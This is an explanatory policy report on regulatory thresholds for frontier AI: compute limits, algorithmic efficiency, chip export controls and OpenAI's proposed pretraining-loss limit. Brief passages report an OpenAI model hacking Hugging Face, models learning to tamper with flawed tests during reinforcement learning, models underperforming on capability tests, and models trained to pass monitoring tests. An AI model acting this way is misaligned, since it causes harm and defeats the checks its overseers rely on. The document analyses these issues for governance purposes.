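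Published estimates of r cover that whole range, largely because they measure different things. The estimate of about 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which used more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023. The researchers fitted an equation relating how well a model predicts standard texts to its size, training data and year of publication, using the year as a proxy for better methods. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months (95 per cent interval 5 to 14 months), which corresponds to an r of about 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3).

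How well a model predicts text is a poor measure of what it gains from reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead combines many benchmarks into a single scale of model capability and test difficulty, which makes it possible to compare models that were never evaluated on the same benchmark. Its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

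The highest estimates, around 60, measure catch-up. They start from a score that some model has already reached and track the least training compute used to match it. They therefore include everything that makes it easier to match a score than to reach it first, such as better data and distillation from the leading model. They also include computation shifted from training to use. If a small model reaches the score by reasoning at length, its training looks very efficient, but whoever runs it needs extra computation for every question.

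Estimates of r from catch-up comparisons can easily come out too high. Llama 3.1 405B used 11.5 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later. Treating that as a trend would give an r of about 350. But Meta's model used an unusually large amount of compute for its ability, so the comparison partly measures the difference between the two companies' methods. An r of 60 is also hard to believe over long periods. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would in two years need less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

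Even so, catch-up is more relevant to a regulator, because a threshold fails in the same way whether a developer invented a better method or copied a stronger model. The regulator would need the rate for dangerous skills, but nobody has measured it well. Developers often tune small models for popular benchmarks, so the compute needed for a good benchmark score probably falls faster than the compute needed to plan a real attack.

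The formula also relies on the doubtful assumption that r is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to the transformer, a network design whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of compute. If later advances work the same way, a small group will benefit less from them than a large company will.

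### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief architect of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and in many cases much less. These include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion). In a follow-up, McCandlish confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning and other later training.

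California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP to identify frontier models, but Anthropic, a leading developer, had been advancing the frontier with less compute than that. This is the clearest evidence so far that the American thresholds are in the wrong place. A Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used at most 2.6 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B did two years earlier. The Claude models of 2026 are far more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than larger training runs.

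According to a note reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic told a writer in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The company added that future models would be much bigger.

McCandlish's statement does not name the models or give a figure for any of them, so "most" could still exclude the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10²⁶, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov's revised guess for an earlier Opus model is 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each. By the formula above, that comes to 7.3 × 10²⁵, which would be below the Californian threshold but well above the European one.

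The statement also covers only released models, and Anthropic had stronger ones that it used internally. It is unclear whether the totals include computation used to generate training data with other models, or what numerical precision was used. Chips can do more operations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, but a law based only on the number of operations treats the two alike.

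According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan argued in the essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had become the main source of new capability. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. He still considered compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but companies needed it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final run. If Kaplan is right, a company's total compute will remain a fair guide to its strength long after the compute used for any one model stops being a useful measure.

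This could be worse news for an international agreement than for California. backslashN called it "really bad news" for proposals that depend on verifying compute. One of these, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less compute than the planners thought, more clusters are big enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods discovered since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a rival would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. By the decay formula, though, that requirement would fall to 10²⁵ FLOP in 7 months to 2.1 years.

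### Capability from outside the training run

A model's training compute doesn't include inference compute, which is used each time someone runs the model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that, on three of four measures, recent progress was best described by separate trends for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step, showed an immediate jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute in the same few months, so Epoch AI could not say how much each had contributed.

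Running a model takes far less compute than training it. Inference uses about 2 FLOP per token for each parameter in use, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning needs 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A thousand attempts at the same problem need 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is one five-millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. An inference limit low enough to cover this use would also cover many ordinary customers.

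It is less certain how far inference can replace training. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training might require only 10²⁴ if extra compute at inference makes up the difference, but these figures are illustrative, not measured. The amount of inference needed to replace a given amount of training probably varies by danger. Repeated attempts help most when the user can quickly recognise a good one. An attacker can try a thousand versions of malicious code in an afternoon, whereas each attempt at a laboratory procedure may take weeks and use up scarce materials.

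DeepSeek used distillation to pass reasoning skills from one of its own models (the teacher) to DeepSeek-V3 (the student). The student's compute total does not include the teacher's compute unless a law requires it, although the student would be weaker without the teacher. But if a regulator added the teacher's compute to every student's total, even a tiny model trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would count as a frontier model.

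How fast dangerous skills spread is easier to observe than the compute behind them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. Distillation, published research and the developers' own advances may each help explain why the lag is so short. A government that relies on examining frontier models before their release has about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar cyber capability.

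Distributed training spreads one run over several sites. The number of operations stays the same, so compute remains as good a guide to capability as before, but an inspector may never see the total. At 40 per cent of full speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours, or 25,000 chips for nearly four months. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 2,500 chips for the same period, and a developer could put 250 in each of ten buildings if it accepted some loss of efficiency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but its accuracy falls when the work is split between cloud providers.

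In late 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* dismissed the worry about hidden training runs, arguing that hardly any company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government about it. That is reasonable for a listed company under domestic law, but less reassuring for a state that wants to cheat on a treaty, or once training costs have fallen. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million and one of 10²⁵ FLOP about $14 million.

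Danger also depends on more than capability. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that American adults were no more likely to experience a cyber incident than when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 that June. Defenders may have used the new models too, or attackers may have been slow to adopt them. A figure for ordinary adults is of little use in judging the risk of a rare attack on a power grid, but it suggests that harm doesn't rise automatically with benchmark scores.

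### Harmless models above the threshold

A fixed threshold also catches more and more models that pose little danger. Chips get cheaper and companies build larger clusters, so a training run that is extraordinary one year becomes routine a few years later. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (Orrick, 2025) that California's law could cover more developers over time.

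*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP and between 45 and 148 would have passed 10²⁶, with each year adding more than the one before. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that some developers may not need such large training runs, which would lower the totals, especially for 10²⁶.

Llama 3.1 405B shows what the extra models may look like. It was among the best open models of mid-2024, and it will always remain above the EU threshold because its training compute is fixed. Many smaller models have since outperformed it. If it didn't cause a catastrophe when it was new, it is unlikely to cause one now that anyone with bad intentions can download a better model.

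Such false alarms create paperwork, and they can also keep dangerous models from being examined. Suppose an office can examine 20 models thoroughly each year. If 20 models exceed the threshold and 5 of them are dangerous, the office examines all 5. If 100 exceed it and the same 5 are dangerous, an office that chose at random would examine one of the 5 on average. It could do better by using other information to choose, but the threshold would no longer do much of the filtering.

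### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

In 2024, before most of these data existed, Sara Hooker published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker mainly argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models kept overtaking much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B within a year, with about a fifth of the training compute. Developers could also improve a model after training in ways that its training compute did not reflect. Hooker added that governments had not explained why risk should change at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and recommended combining thresholds that change with the field with other measures of risk.

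Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds that year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy but considered it the best available first filter. They argued that compute is linked to capability and could be verified, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that a small company that uses little of it never has to deal with the regulator. They also expected governments to update the thresholds and add other measures.

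The two sides therefore agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. They differed mainly on whether training compute correlated with dangerous capability strongly and stably enough to be a useful filter.

Later data support Hooker's argument about stability. Among models built at the same time with similar methods, more compute still generally produces more capability, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI continue to want so much of it. Between models from different years or companies, the relationship is weak. DeepSeek-V3, for example, matches a model trained with more than eleven times as much compute. The correlation that Heim and Koessler relied on was real, but it existed partly because every leading company at the time was improving its models by making training runs bigger.

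Whether training compute works as a first filter depends on the threshold. A first filter can flag harmless models, because the second stage can clear them, but it must not miss many dangerous ones, because no later stage checks the models it misses. By that test, California's 10²⁶ threshold was failing by the end of 2026. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold looks better. If Nesov's guess is roughly right, it still covers the Claude models that California's misses, although McCandlish's "much less" could mean that some fall below even the EU's. Heim and Koessler were also right to advise updating the threshold regularly. American lawmakers had not done so by December 2026, though California's law requires a yearly review of the definition, starting by January 2027.

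Transformer's 2024 defence was based on the observation that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. It acknowledged that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, might change this, and proposed also counting compute used for reinforcement learning or inference. California counts reinforcement learning. McCandlish's total also includes it but is still below 10²⁶, so counting reinforcement learning was not enough.

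### Moving thresholds, test scores and money

Lawmakers could replace the fixed number with a threshold relative to the frontier, such as a tenth of the compute in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that this rule would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which an examining office could plan for. Applying it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

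A relative threshold also stops covering old dangers sooner than a fixed one. Suppose that the largest run is 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵, and a dangerous capability currently takes 10²⁶. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year and r is 3, the threshold rises fourfold while the compute needed for the capability falls to a third, so the ratio between them shrinks twelvefold a year. The capability slips below the threshold after 11 months, compared with 2.1 years for a fixed threshold. A relative threshold is good for finding a danger when it first appears in the largest models, but bad for keeping it out of everyone else's models. Transformer explicitly set aside the question of whether thresholds should rise or fall over the long run, but a government worried about both problems seems to need two thresholds.

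A threshold based on capability would be more direct than one based on training compute. The rule could apply to any model that scores above a certain level, or within a certain distance of the top-scoring model, on a combined scale like that of Ho and colleagues. Transformer objected that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be ruinous for start-ups and mostly a waste of time. A cheap general test could screen models first, so that only those that score well need the expensive tests. But the screening would still happen after training, when someone could already steal the model. It would also give developers a reason to keep their scores down.

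California's criteria for revising its definition show why compute remains attractive. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A test score meets the first criterion poorly, while compute meets the first two reasonably well. None of the criteria concerns how well the definition tracks danger, although the law generally aims to cover models at the frontier.

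Training cost is the other common measure. The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047), a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered some fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The bill adjusted this threshold for inflation but not for the falling price of computation, so the same money would have bought more training every year. A cost test can also miss models from efficient developers. DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research.

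Company-wide spending is harder to keep low than spending on one model. *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists annual AI research spending of more than $500 million among its criteria, alongside revenue, staff numbers, 10²⁶ FLOP and a separate test of capability. If Kaplan is right that frontier research needs enormous compute even when the final training run doesn't, research spending would be a more reliable way to identify the leading companies than the size of any run. A spending threshold would miss a small team that distils a frontier model, or a thief who copies one.

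| Trigger | Can a developer know in advance? | How a dangerous model escapes | How a harmless model gets caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | Yes | Methods improve | Large runs become ordinary |
| Share of the largest run | Only if the largest run is public | The frontier moves on and the danger gets cheaper | The developer used a lot of compute badly |
| Capability score | Only by forecasting | The test misses the skill, or the model underperforms | A good general score without the dangerous skill |
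| Company spending | Yes, roughly | Someone copies or steals a stronger model | A rich company builds modest models |

Developers can avoid each trigger in a different way, so a law that applied when any one of several triggers was met would be harder to avoid than a law with only one. It would also cover more harmless models and be harder to verify abroad, where inspectors might be able to count chips but are unlikely to see a rival's accounts. A treaty may therefore have to keep compute as the main trigger, with a threshold low enough to allow for several years of progress.

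California may come to rely less on thresholds. Recommendations published in November 2026 with the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) included baseline standards for all AI companies and the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor. The cap would regulate this activity regardless of the model's size.

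*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July, the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. The law defines reportable incidents largely by the kind of harm they cause, so lowering its compute threshold to 10²⁵ would probably not have made this one reportable.

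## Observed responses: where effort goes when one measure is limited

A limit on training compute gives developers a reason to look for methods that need less of it, and each new method weakens the limit. But algorithmic efficiency was rising quickly before any government limited compute, so a limit has shifted effort toward efficiency only if efficiency improved faster under the limit than it would have without it.

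No country has capped the size of training runs. The closest thing to a test of such a cap is the set of US export controls that have restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. These controls limit the chips available to Chinese companies but not American ones, so comparing the two groups may show how a shortage of compute affects research.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

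The 2022 controls covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The American chip maker Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and then the H800, versions of its leading chips with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. For AI training, the H800 did arithmetic as fast as the unrestricted H100.

A year later, the United States stopped relying on connection speed and limited arithmetic performance instead. A chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, could do 148 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. This gave it a score of 2,368, just under 2,400, one of the rule's cut-offs.

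The H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, which the rule did not limit. Memory speed matters most for inference, because the chip has to read the model's parameters for each token it produces. The controls therefore sharply cut each chip's training capacity but left China with a good chip for running models, shortly before reasoning models made such chips more valuable. The United States blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and began to allow them again that summer.

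Nvidia openly designed products to comply with the cut-offs by falling just below them, which is clear evidence of displacement. However, slowing down a connection is much easier than discovering a better way to train a model.

### What Chinese developers did with fewer chips

DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. To cope with the slow connections between chips, its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage that traffic and limited how many machines could work on any one token. The export controls probably caused these changes, because Nvidia had slowed the connections to comply with the controls.

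DeepSeek's workarounds for its restricted chips seem to have worked. By DeepSeek's own figures, each chip did about 340 trillion useful operations a second during pretraining, almost exactly the rate Meta achieved with unrestricted chips on Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek reached that rate partly by using 8-bit arithmetic, which its chips can perform about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic Meta used.

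DeepSeek-V3 needed less than a tenth as many operations as Meta's model, which its handling of the connections doesn't explain. A large part of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Google researchers published the modern form of the idea in 2017, and the French company Mistral released a popular open model based on it in 2023, though neither faced a shortage caused by export controls.

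The following table compares later Chinese models with two from American companies. The estimate for gpt-oss-120B comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Each of the other estimates is the product of the developer's published parameter count, its published token count and six.

| Model | Developer | Subject to US chip controls? | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
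|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | DeepSeek | Yes | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek | Yes | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | Alibaba | Yes | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Moonshot AI | Yes | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | Meta | No | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120B (August 2025) | OpenAI | No | 5 × 10²⁴ |

All six models use a mixture of experts. Meta and OpenAI adopted the design even though they could buy as many chips as they could afford, probably because it also makes a model cheaper to run. The comparison is lopsided because American companies usually publish such details only for open-weight models, and their best closed models may have used far more compute. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that efficiency also rose quickly at American companies with closed models.

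Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly on the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek-V3 was about a factor of two behind the leading American models of a year earlier. On those figures, a model that cost an eighth as much as the American ones would be unremarkable. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but his fourfold rate is within the range that independent researchers have measured.

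Efficiency did not fully make up for the lack of compute. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The company said it intended to use more.

### Copied answers and uncounted chips

The Chinese results could look impressive even if the controls had no effect on research. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models' outputs for distillation. DeepSeek later denied doing this deliberately when pretraining DeepSeek-V3, but acknowledged that the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. In either case, DeepSeek's training total leaves out compute that OpenAI had used. Epoch AI finds the same gap in many rules based on compute.

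Suppose the compute that a Chinese company needs for a certain capability falls sixfold in a year, while the compute a leading American company needs falls threefold. If copying the leader's answers halves the compute a follower needs, copying explains the whole difference, and the controls contributed nothing to it.

Companies may also have had more chips than the rules implied. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, reportedly bought about 10,000 A100 chips before the controls began, and DeepSeek could buy the H800 legally until October 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for nearly five clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3. Extra chips help make training more efficient indirectly, by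 letting companies run the experiments that lead to efficient methods.

Published research biases the comparison in the other direction by making any effect of the controls harder to see. DeepSeek described its methods in detail, so American companies could adopt them. If the controls did speed up Chinese research, the unrestricted companies also got some of the benefit.

The controls clearly led DeepSeek to put some of its engineering effort into working around slow connections between chips. The evidence that they sped up algorithmic progress overall is weak. A stricter limit might still have that effect, because stockpiles and smuggling relieved some of the pressure from these controls.

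### Algorithms that need scale

A cap on the size of each training run would also differ from a chip shortage. Companies short of chips have to run fewer of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Under a cap, a leading company could keep all its chips and use the compute it saved for experiments. Its efficiency might therefore rise faster than DeepSeek's did under export controls.

However, many algorithms become more useful as training compute grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures. Mixture of experts might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Some innovations do harm at small scale. Researchers who could not train large models would gain less from such algorithms and might never notice that they work.

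Davidson asks what would happen if AI took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed, but one of his hypothetical examples also applies to a cap on training compute. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2026 model would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP with the old algorithms, so the new ones are 3.3 times as efficient. In a run of only 10²⁵ FLOP, the new algorithms would have matched the old ones at 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times.

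Without a cap, the company advances each year as if its compute had grown tenfold, with chips contributing a factor of 3 and algorithms a factor of 3.3. With a cap at the 2025 level, it advances by a factor of 2.5, which is 40 per cent of its former pace on a logarithmic scale (log 2.5 / log 10 = 0.40). The cap removes all the growth from larger runs and about a quarter of the growth from algorithms.

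Davidson considers scale dependence a small effect because he believes companies measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow enough in that time to inflate the result by much. The effect would be larger under a cap set far below current practice, where methods discovered in big runs would lose more of their value. But researchers have mostly looked for methods that work well in ever-larger runs because their employers wanted those. Under a permanent cap, they would look for methods that work best at the permitted size, and nobody knows how many of those are left to find.

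### Restricting research as well as compute

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement that tries to prevent this substitution. They want to stop progress towards superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The draft also restricts research that would advance progress towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

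The halt might have to last for decades, and a compute limit alone could not sustain it that long. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10²¹ in ten years, too little even to require monitoring. If efficiency improves 1.8-fold a year, the low end of one published range, the same capability will take 2.8 × 10²³, still well below the prohibited level. The parties could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually be regulating ordinary university computers.

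Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. The draft allows up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At 40 per cent of full speed, these chips could run a 10²⁰ FLOP experiment in less than five hours and a 10²² FLOP one, the size at which a developer would need approval, in 18 days. The coalition would therefore rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as chip monitoring. Algorithms whose benefits depend on scale would make the coalition's task easier, because tests on 16 chips may show little of their eventual value.

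The coalition would also have to define the forbidden research. This would presumably include methods for training one model across many scattered computers, since they would undermine verification. Other work would be harder to classify, such as a technique for understanding a model's internal workings, which might make the model safer but also help someone build a better one. Researchers could get around a narrow definition by moving to neighbouring topics, while a broad one would stop a good deal of harmless science.

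Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would have major drawbacks. The world would go without useful capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would suffer losses. They also concede that the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the current course would. The compute limit is strict by today's standards. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could legally train an equivalent model, although people could continue to use existing ones.

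These burdens are justified only if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe. Their argument about substitution applies more widely. Any agreement meant to hold capability steady for many years has to deal with better algorithms, whether by restricting research, lowering its compute limits, or limiting something more closely tied to capability than compute.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss

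On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a limit of that last kind. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text at the end of pretraining. For a text of n tokens, the pretraining loss is:

L = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)]

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity, e^L, is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average uncertainty. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's perplexity was about 2.7. At a loss of about 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, perplexity is about 2.1.

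At least for pretraining, a limit on loss is harder to get around than a cap on training compute. If a company discovers a more efficient way to pretrain, it can build a better model without using more compute, but the model's loss will still fall toward the limit.

Pachocki's essay proposes that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

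Loss may reach that range soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the later rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. The data cover only 13 models, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the shape of the curve might be partly an artefact of measurement.

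Companies cannot yet compare their losses directly, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code and divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would appear to have reached the range that worries Pachocki. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would largely solve this problem.

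### Similar loss, different capabilities

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, published the company's loss curve and welcomed the attempt to find common measures. The main objection was that pretraining loss contains no information about reinforcement learning. The data below show loss alongside Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reproduce the same data.

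| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models, on Anthropic's scale | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, so 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Epoch AI's public scores for o1 and o3, about 143 and 147, are close to Anthropic's, so the pattern doesn't depend on a private test.

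A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Loss still helps researchers forecast how capable a model will be straight after pretraining. But a regulator who knew only a model's loss could estimate its minimum capability reasonably well and would have little idea of its maximum.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Ivanov measured each base model's loss with a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, then fitted a linear equation predicting capability from loss and release date. At a constant loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, with a 95 per cent interval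 of 35 to 75 per cent.

If the result carries over to closed models, a loss limit could at most halve the pace of progress. That might still be worthwhile. However, none of the developers in the sample was under a loss limit. Companies under one might put more effort into other methods, and progress would then be faster than Ivanov's estimate.

### A predicted shift to reinforcement learning

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan expects that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies will do more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model learns to tamper with a test if a flawed exercise gives full marks for doing so. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and it says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

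The shift is a prediction, because nobody has tried a loss limit. The closest evidence comes from companies that had no such limit. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers stopped scaling up pretraining and turned to reinforcement learning, which produced o1 and o3. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the progress therefore came from later stages of training. DeepSeek also shifted effort to later stages. Training after pretraining took about 0.2 per cent of the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, but for V3.2, a year later, it cost more than 10 per cent as much as pretraining.

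These cases show that companies can make the switch and benefit from it. They also mean that an increase in reinforcement learning after a loss limit would not prove that the limit caused it. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to better models just as companies were turning to alternatives.

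How dangerous such a shift would be depends on two uncertainties. The first is how far reinforcement learning can go without better pretraining. It uses compute inefficiently because a model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single verdict, whereas pretraining gives it feedback on every token. Larsen, Lifland and Westover nevertheless think, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), that today's pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to make them superhuman AI researchers. The second is whether an extra unit of capability from reinforcement learning is riskier than one from pretraining. The incidents make this plausible, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage.

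Companies could also keep pretraining but deliberately worsen their models' measured loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, which would make its loss infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch this. Unusual training data or a different training objective could raise the loss less conspicuously, and it may be unclear whether the company had a legitimate reason for using them. An auditor might have to train the model a little further to find out what it can do.

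Research would continue even if everyone complied honestly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that companies would use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused discoveries an overhang. Someone could steal or leak it, and capability could jump back towards its old trend if the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a standard that also limited progress in pretraining algorithms, which brings back the problems of restricting research. They still support a loss limit on its own, because a delay is useful unless the later jump outweighs it, and companies could add further limits once they had agreed on one.

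### Combining measures

Kaplan's criticisms apply mainly to a limit based on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki's essay itself lists four challenges, one of which is that loss does not capture progress outside pretraining. The others are that companies are difficult to compare, that a given loss is not linked to any particular danger, and that it is uncertain how low loss can go. The essay does not specify which other measurements would accompany loss.

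Anthropic's more specific proposal would keep sharing loss data and track three further quantities: the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring general capability would have caught o3, and the other two measures relate more directly to the feared loss of control than a prediction score does. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, where they could check models the public never sees. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) found no comparable outside check in Pachocki's essay or in a later one by OpenAI's leaders.

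Companies could get around the additional measures too. For example, a company could train its model on the monitoring tests until the model passed them. Companies would also have to agree on how to calculate each measure, and they have not yet agreed on how to calculate loss.

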